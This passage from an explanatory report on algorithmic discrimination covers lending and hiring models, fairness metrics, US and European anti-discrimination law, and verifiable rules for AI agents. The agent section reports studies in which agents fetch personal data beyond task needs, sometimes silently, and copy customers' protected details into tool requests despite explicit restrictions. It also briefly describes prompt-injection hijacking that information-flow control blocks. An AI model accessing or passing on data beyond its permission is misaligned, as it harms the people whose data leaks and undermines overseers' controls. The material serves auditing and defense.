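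Someone has to decide how much accuracy the lender may lose. Sharma notes an argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its "business objective", and that a less accurate model may fail it. That argument doesn't excuse a lender from choosing the first model in the table, which loses no accuracy. Small differences in accuracy can also come with noticeable differences in decisions. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their lending model, it became slightly more accurate but would approve fewer Black applicants. A regulator that allowed no loss of accuracy would require that model, if the law permitted it.

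### Meeting the limit without helping anyone

The lender that approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B can satisfy the four-fifths rule by refusing another 20 people in group A. That brings the ratio to 48/60, or 0.8, but nobody in group B gains. This is called *levelling down*. It can't happen where the number of places is fixed, as when an employer has ten jobs to fill, because each refusal frees a place for someone else. Where the number isn't fixed, a regulator can also require that the total not fall, as Imana and colleagues recommend for Meta's impressions.

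A measure can also count the wrong thing. If Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by sex is zero. Imana and colleagues propose counting people instead of impressions. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that separate limits for race and sex can miss people who belong to two groups. An advertisement shown to 50 Black men and 50 white women is balanced by race and by sex, even though no Black woman sees it.

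Under the settlement, an advertisement with 1,000 impressions also counts the same as one with a million. Using data on 32,867 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company allowed to exempt 19% of advertisements could exempt 79% of impressions by choosing the advertisements with the most impressions. They have no evidence that Meta does this, and impressions may vary less among housing advertisements. Separate targets for large and small advertisers would close this loophole.

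A lender can also tune its model to the auditor's sample. With 200 applicants from each group, chance typically moves the measured gap by about five percentage points in either direction. If the lender tries fifty models that each have a true gap of ten points, and their chance errors are unrelated, the smallest measured gap will probably be close to zero. A lender searching in good faith for a less discriminatory model runs the same risk. The remedy is to test the chosen model on new applicants, where the gap will return to about ten points.

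Biased records are harder to deal with. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 borrowers and half of each group repays, but loan officers record 100 of group A's defaulters as having repaid and 100 of group B's repayers as having defaulted. The file then shows 600 repayers in A and 400 in B. A model that reproduces the file perfectly will have no errors in either group and perfect calibration when tested against the file, but it will refuse a fifth of group B's reliable applicants and none of group A's.

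The best argument for requiring equal decision rates is that they don't rely on those records. The adverse impact ratio here is 0.67, so the four-fifths rule would flag the model. But if the difference in repayment were real, the rule would also flag a perfectly accurate model. A lender can reduce the problem with the records by predicting an outcome that its staff have less power to distort, such as the amount of money received by a certain date.

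### Estimating race from surname and address

Meta doesn't record its users' race, so it estimates race from surname and address. Many American lenders do the same. The usual method, *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If an applicant with that name lives in an area that is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 30,000 white Americans, the odds are three to one that the applicant is Black. Meta assigns people to a group when the probability reaches 50%. Guidehouse found in artificial data that the choice of threshold affects the measured variance.

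Random errors in group labels make gaps in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the lender's file mislabels 20% of each group, regardless of their finances. The approval rate for people labelled A is then 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 48 = 59.2%, and for those labelled B it is 50.8%. The ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.86, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

Errors that depend on where people live can instead make the gap look larger. Suppose the method labels everyone in group A correctly but mislabels 200 members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods. Those 200 have an approval rate of 70%, while the other 800 members of group B have a rate of 42.5%. The measured rates are then 63.3% for group A and 42.5% for group B, and the ratio falls to 0.67. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of error dominates can't tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than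 the measured one.

Defenders reply that an imperfect estimate is better than no check. An auditor can also repeat the analysis under different assumptions. Coots and colleagues first weighted each borrower by the estimated probabilities, then assigned each one to the most likely group, and reached similar conclusions both times. Repeating the analysis this way guards against a badly chosen threshold, but not against errors in the probabilities. To check those, an auditor needs some people whose race is already known, such as the North Carolina voters in Imana's tests.

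## What anti-discrimination law forbids

Courts have applied versions of both rules for decades. In American law, disparate treatment law is the closest match to an input ban. Disparate impact law constrains outcomes, but less strictly than the fixed limits in Meta's settlement, because a firm may keep an unequal result it can justify.

### Disparate treatment and chosen stand-ins

A disparate treatment case depends on why someone made a decision, and accurate statistics are no defence. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer because the statute protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man. For the same reason, the invented lender can't defend its use of a group column by showing that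 it makes the scores more accurate.

The law also forbids deliberately using a stand-in for a protected attribute. Oklahoma once exempted people from its literacy test for voters if they or their ancestors could vote at the start of 1866, when very few Black Americans could. The clause didn't mention race, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1915.

Most criteria that correlate with an attribute also serve some other purpose. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before he qualified for a pension. Older workers are more likely to be close to a pension, but the Court held that firing someone to avoid pension costs is not the same as firing them because of age. The Court added that an employer would be discriminating by age if it targeted people near a pension because it assumed they were old.

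A decision-maker can know that a policy will harm a group without having a discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for public jobs, although more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Court upheld the policy in 1979, explaining that a discriminatory purpose means adopting a policy because it harms a group, not merely in spite of the harm.

These cases do not cover most of the proxies that a model learns by itself. If loan officers add the prepaid phone question to screen out group B, that is disparate treatment. If the training procedure gives the phone a weight of −0.12, and the managers keep the model because it makes money, they are acting in spite of the effect on group B. A regression has no purpose, so a plaintiff has to find a person who had a discriminatory one. Nobody intended the racial gap in Gillis's simulation, for instance.

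The 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina applied the same idea to proxies meant to help a racial group. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that universities could still consider an essay about how race had affected an applicant's life, but could not use essays to rebuild the system the Court had struck down. His reason, quoted from an 1867 case, was that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly."

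It is unclear how far that warning extends. A selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a process that reserves places for the top students at each middle school. The school board wanted a more diverse intake, and the share of offers going to Asian American applicants fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, partly because it treats every applicant alike, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. An organisation may therefore have some freedom to consider results when it chooses race-neutral criteria.

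### The three-step effects test

Disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It already required a high-school diploma for better jobs, and it added two aptitude tests on the day Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The company had never shown that the diploma or the tests predicted performance. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the requirements were illegal whatever the company had intended, and Congress wrote that rule into Title VII in 1991.

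The test has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by naming an alternative that would meet the same need with less unequal effects, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

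Suppose a court applied a similar test to the invented lender, which refuses everyone with a prepaid phone. The lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the plaintiff passes the first step. The lender answers that having a prepaid phone predicts default. This is true, but the lender's decisions are right for only 56% of applicants. The plaintiff then points to the question about missed phone bills, which gives the right decision for 70% of applicants and approves 54% of group A and 46% of group B. The lender would probably then lose, and nobody would need to know why its model had selected the phone.

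A plaintiff may be unable to say which of a large model's inputs caused the harm. Title VII lets the plaintiff challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to housing. A Dallas non-profit objected that a state agency was giving too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers such effects. It also required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, because otherwise firms might adopt quotas to protect themselves.

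Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by race or using different cut-offs for different races, even to reduce a disparity. For employment tests, this rules out the most accurate way to limit a gap in decision rates.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate impact liability wherever the government could. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then stopped investigating complaints based only on unequal effects. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* gives the cut-off as September 30, 2025. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Democratic congressman Bobby Scott attributed the decision to the order.

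In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its own discriminatory-effects rules and leaving courts to interpret the Fair Housing Act (HUD, 2026).

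The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the change that matters most to lenders in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and in force since July 21. *Regulation B* deletes the "effects test" that had been part of the rules under the Act since 1977, when they took their modern form under the Federal Reserve, and states that the Act doesn't provide for such a test.

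The official commentary keeps one exception, under which a neutral criterion is still illegal if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of a protected characteristic. Because the exception covers advantaging, it can also apply to attempts to narrow a gap between groups. The bonus for prepaid phones that closed the gap in the lender's scores looks very much like a proxy applied to advantage group B. Under the same wording, leaving the phone's learned weight of −0.12 in place would be legal, provided nobody meant any harm by it.

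The CFPB bases the change mainly on the statute's text. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact liability in laws with phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in the employment statutes and "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve had relied on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB replies that Congress did not enact those reports.

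Opponents have a good textual answer. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court also found liability for effects in a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property loans and is worded much like the credit statute. The CFPB attributes this to the section's exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. Opponents also note that the credit statute makes punitive damages depend partly on whether a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB says this wording could refer to degrees of intent. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), state attorneys general raised similar objections and added that the CFPB was wrong to assume consumers would keep broad protection without the effects test.

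The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows claims based on a lending policy's discriminatory effects. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that borrowers can still bring such claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and about other loans under some state laws. They can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, since courts no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes.

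The National Fair Housing Alliance, which says the rule increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms, sued in May 2026. Its co-plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the parties will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

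In comments on the draft rule, critics argued that intent is especially hard to prove for automated credit models. The CFPB answered that lenders remain liable for proxies and pretexts. It added that liability for effects could burden AI developers and make it harder to use their models to widen access to credit. It declined to say what statistical evidence would establish an intended proxy, or whether lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. A cautious lender might therefore stop running the tests that could reveal a proxy.

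In employment, the main remaining federal text is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, but none seems to have appeared by the end of November. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC said that its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the EEOC has also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

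Title VII remains in force, and a rejected applicant can still sue an employer over unequal effects, but must now do so without the agency's investigators.

### The claim that effects tests force discrimination

The constitutional argument behind these changes would also apply to many outcome constraints on AI. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause protects individuals from racial classification by the government. The CFPB reasons that if the government penalises firms for unequal results, a firm that wants to avoid liability has to look at the racial results of its policies and change its decisions because of them. The government would then be pushing firms to do what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do. The CFPB doesn't rest its rule on this argument, and says only that its reading of the statute avoids the problem.

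The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the commission's guidelines on unequal effects are unconstitutional. The department says the guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination". Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the opinion's alternative of using unequal effects only to "smoke out intentional discrimination". An employer would be liable only if the effects strongly suggested that it had meant to discriminate.

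That would make learned proxies almost impossible to challenge. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, the opinion also presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would allow challenges only to those with "no plausible job-relatedness". A developer can nearly always say that an input improved the model's predictions.

Former leaders of the EEOC replied that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. He wrote it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared an effects lawsuit. The Court's majority held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed, because the city lacked strong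 evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

The majority did not hold the effects test unconstitutional. It said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance, but may not discard the results because of race without that strong evidence. The distinction applies readily to software, where comparing several models before any applicant has a score looks like permitted planning, and overriding a model's decisions about actual applicants looks like what New Haven did.

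The constitutional argument is strongest against networks like those of Lohaus and colleagues, which met a limit on unequal results by recognising the protected attribute. It is weaker against a lender that replaces the phone question with the one about missed bills. That lender uses group data to choose between two models, but the model it picks applies one rule to everyone and doesn't work by detecting anyone's group. The CFPB doesn't distinguish between these cases, since it objects even to lenders analysing their policies by protected group. Commenters pointed out that the CFPB gave no examples of creditors using protected characteristics to avoid liability. They also argued that loans, unlike university places, are not in fixed supply, so approving one applicant need not mean refusing another.

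In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which calls disparate impact liability "a longstanding, constitutional tool". It says that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that state and federal law still cover practices with a discriminatory intent or effect. The attorneys general agree with the Justice Department that effects can expose hidden intent but, unlike the department, they also want to remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it tells firms in those states how their chief law enforcers interpret the existing ones.

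The dispute also affects data collection. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the demographic make-up of their workforce every year. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). Opponents said that the agency would lose a tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The Justice Department's opinion has also made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintended bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

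### State law and private lawsuits

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't end discriminatory-effects claims under state law or by private plaintiffs. Several states have made such claims easier. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, says Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened liability for discriminatory effects in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* says the state's rules also cover facial analysis software and automated screening of job applications. Maryland wrote a discriminatory effects standard into its housing law in May 2026.

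Illinois uses both kinds of rule in one statute. Since January 2026, it has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and it separately forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for such a group. The effects rule also covers proxies that legislators didn't think of.

A state can use anti-discrimination law to challenge a single input to a model. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that its underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. She didn't have to show that anyone at Earnest intended this. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Earnest could have justified using the input.

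Colorado has regulated AI in general differently from insurance. Its 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Colorado's ordinary civil rights law still applies.

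The state's 2021 insurance law is more demanding. An insurer may not use outside consumer data or a model if doing so disproportionately harms a protected group to a degree that the data's reasonable connection to insurance costs can't explain. This is close to the input accountability test of Bartlett and colleagues, with insurance costs as the target. In 2025 the state extended its rules on how insurers must govern such models from life insurance to car and health insurance. A 2023 draft on testing would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and to investigate any racial gap in approval rates of five percentage points or more.

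States also have to defend their own enforcement. In March 2026, fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued HUD over guidance that, they say, requires local housing agencies to limit protections that go beyond federal law in order to receive funding (*State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement*, National Law Review, 2026).

The best-known private case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the claims about unequal effects go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In 2025 she let the age claim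 proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But they show how important the effects test is, because Mobley's claim about intent failed early and the case continued without that claim.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

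EU and UK law also divide discrimination into two categories, but define them differently. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination usually has no such defence, apart from age discrimination and a few specific exceptions, so whether using a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination can determine whether it is lawful.

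A rule can discriminate directly even if the people who made it had a good motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of pensionable age swim for free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so when Mr and Mrs James were both 61, she swam for free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help people with low incomes, but the House of Lords ruled that it had discriminated directly against him because pensionable age itself depended on sex.

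European courts describe such a criterion as *inextricably linked* to the attribute. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. In 2013 it held that a French employer had directly discriminated on grounds of sexual orientation by giving benefits to employees who married but not to those who entered a civil partnership, because same-sex couples could not marry at the time. But it has treated rules that disadvantage part-time workers as indirect sex discrimination, because some part-time workers are men, even though most are women.

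A strong correlation is therefore not enough for direct discrimination, and a perfect two-way match isn't necessary. Everyone refused a job for being pregnant is a woman, but most women are not pregnant. Suppose half of a company's applicants are women and 3% of those women are pregnant. On the measure used by Datta and colleagues, the association between pregnancy and sex is only about 0.01. The association between the prepaid phone and group is 0.16, yet the phone would probably be assessed as indirect discrimination, because 20% of group A have one too. A statistical threshold that classed the phone, but not pregnancy, as direct discrimination would get both cases wrong in European law.

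Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers had been too quick to treat biased software as indirect discrimination. A model could learn a criterion inextricably linked to sex or race. Using it would be direct discrimination, for which the company would have no general defence, even if nobody knew about the criterion. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Hilde Weerts and the same three researchers developed a test for this, based on whether the criterion has *proxy capacity*, meaning a close enough link to the attribute, and whether the model uses it. Tschantz distinguished the same two properties in everyday talk about proxies.

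This is a promising way to apply the old cases, but it leaves open the hard question of how to treat learned proxies. The courts developed the doctrine for rules that someone could read, such as a pension age. A model may combine hundreds of inputs into an internal score that identifies the group for 98.5% of people, as three typical answers on the loan form do. Because that link is very close but not exact, a court could reasonably rule either way. A claimant would also need access to the model to show that it uses the score.

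Indirect discrimination is easier to show, because the claimant only needs evidence of the disadvantage. In 2020, a court in Bologna applied the concept to an algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders by reliability. The algorithm lowered the ranking of anyone who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time. It didn't record why a rider was absent, so riders who missed a shift to strike, a protected activity, were ranked lower just like those who had simply not turned up. The court found that this discriminated indirectly against riders who took part in strikes.

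### One model under each regime

Suppose a company's model never received anyone's race but learned a proxy for it during training, and nobody at the company intended this or knew about it. The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply.

| Regime | Does it cover the model? | What would decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Probably not | Whether a person chose or kept the proxy because of race |
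| US consumer credit, under the 2026 CFPB rule | No | A borrower would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute |
| US mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act | Yes, through its effects | Whether the model caused the gap, and whether the lender can justify it |
| US hiring, under Title VII | Yes, through its effects | Job-relatedness and less discriminatory alternatives, in a private lawsuit without an EEOC investigation |
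| State laws that cover effects, as in New Jersey or Massachusetts | Yes, through its effects | Whether the company can justify the practice |
| Colorado insurance law | Yes, if the model uses outside consumer data or is itself a predictive model | Whether the harm to the group exceeds what insurance costs can explain |
| EU and UK indirect discrimination | Yes, if it puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage | Whether the model is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
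| EU and UK direct discrimination | Only if the proxy is inextricably linked to race and the model uses it | How close the link is; lack of intent is no defence, and justification is usually unavailable |

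## Rules that can be checked when the system is an agent

The legal tests assume that someone can find out what a model received. That is much harder with an *agent*, an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and chooses what to look up and which tools to use.

The people who write a ban can't always list an agent's inputs in advance, so the ban has to cover what the agent fetches, infers and passes on. Suppose an employer asks an agent to choose applicants for interview and removes names and photographs from the application form. The agent follows a link on a résumé to check a past project, and the page shows the applicant's photograph. The agent then writes a summary for a second agent that ranks the candidates, and the summary mentions that "she" took a year off in 2023. The second agent now has the applicant's sex and a hint that she had a child, although the employer supplied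 neither.

### What agents fetch and pass on

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fetch personal data that a task doesn't need. Its 1,182 cases cover 16 areas such as healthcare and human resources. Before testing any agent, the researchers fixed the minimum information for each task, counting an item as necessary only if an agent couldn't complete the task without it. In one case, the agent has to report two of a patient's laboratory results. It can request those two fields or the whole record, which includes the patient's national identity number and home address. In another, a user asks for a scholarship report, and a spreadsheet with the same file name contains details of the student's psychiatric treatment.

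All ten agents fetched data they didn't need, even though nobody attacked or tricked them. The small Llama 3.2 3B did so in 7% of cases, the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 52%, the highest. Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched more unnecessary data, although GPT-5.1 completed 86% of its tasks and fetched unnecessary data in only 21% of cases.

An auditor who read only the agents' answers would have missed some of the unnecessary data access. In 6.6% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched unnecessary data and revealed none of it, even when the researchers asked a follow-up question designed to draw it out. One type of case tested inference from data such as a list of purchases that suggested a pregnancy. Follow-up questions drew out the sensitive fact in 53% of these cases on average, more than for any other type.

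Zhang and colleagues tested five agents with an instruction to avoid unnecessary data. The instruction helped, but more than half of the problem remained in every agent. The rate fell from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1. The models are from 2025, the records were synthetic, and another reviewer might set some of the minimums differently. The study also didn't test whether the extra data changed any decision about a person.

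Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied what information agents pass on. They gave five models a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool request, the structured message an agent sends to other software. The task was to draft a product offer. Most prompts included a memo saying, with varying insistence, that the request needed the customer's details. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the researchers also told the model to restrict its use of those details.

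The models copied at least one detail into the request in 40 of those 90 sessions. Under the strictest wording, which ranked the ban above any memo, they did so in 8 of 30 sessions. Each of the three Claude models still copied a detail at least once under that wording, and the two DeepSeek models copied none. When a model broke the rule, it copied an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details.

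Dong and colleagues ran each combination of model, memo and rule only once and captured the requests instead of sending them, so the percentages are too rough to rank the models. But the experiment shows a gap in ordinary access controls, because the models had permission to see every detail they copied.

### Access limits and tracked labels

The easiest rule to check is one that forbids the agent from retrieving listed items. An employer can enforce it outside the model, with a database that returns only permitted fields and a block on web searches for applicants' names. The employer can check whether the limits held by reading the log of the agent's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that whoever owns the workflow should set the limits together with a data steward, privacy reviewer or subject expert, instead of leaving them to the agent.

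An agent sometimes needs a banned item for part of its job, such as dates of birth for background checks when age must not affect the shortlist. *Information-flow control* handles this by attaching labels to data and keeping them attached as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives combined data the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. By default, FIDES labels a model's output as if it came from everything the model had read. An ordinary program, separate from the model, checks the labels before each tool request goes out.

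The strongest guarantee of this kind is *noninterference*. It requires that changing the labelled data never changes what an observer can see:

output(x, s) = output(x, s′)

Here x is all the permitted data, and s and s′ are any two values of the labelled data. If the agent acts partly at random, each output must have the same probability under s as under s′. If the labelled data is date of birth and the output is the shortlist, this is an exact statement of a ban on weighing date of birth.

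FIDES enforces *explicit secrecy*, which stops labelled data from flowing directly into an output but lets it influence which tool the agent uses next. Costa and colleagues don't enforce noninterference because it would be too restrictive. Once an agent had read anything secret, it would essentially have to stop using tools whose effects outsiders can see. A policy can also let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer about hidden data, since an answer that short can't carry much information.

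These compromises make sense for the attacks FIDES is meant to stop, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions that hijack the agent. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every such attack in a standard benchmark. But an agent needs much less information to discriminate. It can reject an applicant because of the yes-or-no answer to "Is this applicant over 50?" without copying anything. The other systems surveyed in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) are also built mainly to stop untrusted data from steering an agent's tools.

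NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for indirect influence in the log of a finished run. It first searches a tool request for copied or paraphrased material. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the suspect data and checks whether the agent would still have made the request. On 400 test scenarios, it achieved an F1 score of 0.928 at detecting flows, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. But Cai and colleagues wrote those scenarios around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint is designed to find. NeuroTaint also can't prevent a rejection, because it audits the run only after it has finished.

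Even perfect tracking covers only the data someone has labelled. If the employer labels date of birth but not graduation year, the agent can estimate age from the graduation year without breaking any rule. Labelling every proxy isn't realistic, since in the Singapore résumé experiment a list of languages was enough to reveal ethnicity. Tracking can therefore support the claim that the agent did not use the date-of-birth field, but not that it did not use age.

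The company that builds the agent, or the employer that runs it, has to install the tracking. An outside auditor can check the policy and the logs, and plant distinctive false values to see whether they turn up somewhere forbidden.

### Paired tests of whole runs

A paired test checks whether changing an applicant's protected attribute, along with the details that reveal it, changes the agent's behaviour by no more than a set amount. It doesn't require anyone to know which item carried the information.

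A test of an agent has to cover the whole run. An agent might invite two equally qualified applicants to interview but search the web for only one of them, or ask only one for an extra reference. The tester compares which sources the agent opened, what it requested and what it told other agents, as well as the decision. This requires a sandbox, a closed copy of the agent's tools with invented web pages and records. The invented material has to match each version of the applicant. If the name is Fatimah on the résumé but Emily on the linked page, the test measures how the agent handles a contradiction instead of how it responds to the name.

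Published tests haven't gone this far. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) usefully measures whether a model asks for more information about some groups than others before deciding. But each test is a single call to a model, which can request more information but receives none because no tool runs. The dataset contains 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. In the four hiring tests where the name had a detectable effect, the effect was small, and applicants whose names suggested white men received the lowest scores.

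The same researchers caught a statistical mistake in their own earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores with the gap between two runs on an identical application. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which they read as substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is wider on average than the difference between two, so the ratio would be 2.25 with bell-shaped noise and no discrimination. A fair comparison corrects for this factor, or uses the variation between repeated runs to simulate how far apart six scores would fall by chance.

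A tester who compares only two versions of an application can also mistake ordinary variation in the output for an effect of the banned input. Dong and colleagues changed a customer's income between $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000 in a task where the model was not allowed to use it. The model's outputs differed in 58 of 60 pairs of requests with different incomes, but they also differed, mostly in wording, in all 120 pairs with the same income. The model chose the "standard" product every time. A tester should therefore decide beforehand which differences count and run identical applications more than once.

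Writing thousands of matched applications by hand is slow, so the method in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) has language models write neutral résumés first and add the signs of identity in a separate step. The paper warns that this second step could introduce stereotyped or unrealistic details, and suggests that people review a sample.

Paired tests miss any attribute or proxy that the tester didn't think to change. They also can't show whether a resulting change in the agent's behavior was justified. An employer can run the tests before using an agent, and so can an outside auditor with access to the sandbox and a budget for the runs. A developer can test its model with typical tools, but it won't know which databases each employer will connect.

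### Reliance compared with the evidence

When a changed detail may be relevant to the job, the employer can make the narrower claim that the agent gives the detail no more weight than its predictive value supports. Wu and Xiao, whose language models relied on fields that predicted nothing, provide a way to check this claim. They subtract a reference method's reliance from the model's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. An interval entirely above zero indicates *excess* reliance, and one entirely below zero indicates a *shortfall*, meaning that the model underuses useful information.

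Suppose the agent's decisions shift by 12 percentage points when commuting distance changes to values typical of another group, but a regression on past hires supports a shift of only 4, so the estimated excess is 8 points. The agent fails if the interval around that estimate runs from 3 to 13, but the employer needs more data if it runs from −2 to 18.

This takes more data than a paired test. The employer needs past cases with known outcomes and enough information about group membership to work out which values are typical of each group. The employer knows how well people performed only if it hired them, and a manager's biased ratings would make the reference biased too. The method also works only for details that can go into a regression, which rules out most of a covering letter.

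An agent may collect different information about each applicant, leaving no common set of fields for the regression. One solution is to make the agent fill in a fixed form for each applicant before it ranks anyone, and to test the ranking step on those forms. This test misses bias in how the agent filled in the forms. An auditor also depends on the employer's cooperation, because usually only the employer has the outcome records.

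### Monitors and shields

An outcome monitor tracks the agent's decisions and tests whether the gap between groups stays within a limit. It needs only the decisions and each applicant's group, so it works however the agent reached them. It can't separate unfair treatment from differences in qualifications, and an employer can game it in the ways described for lenders and advertisers.

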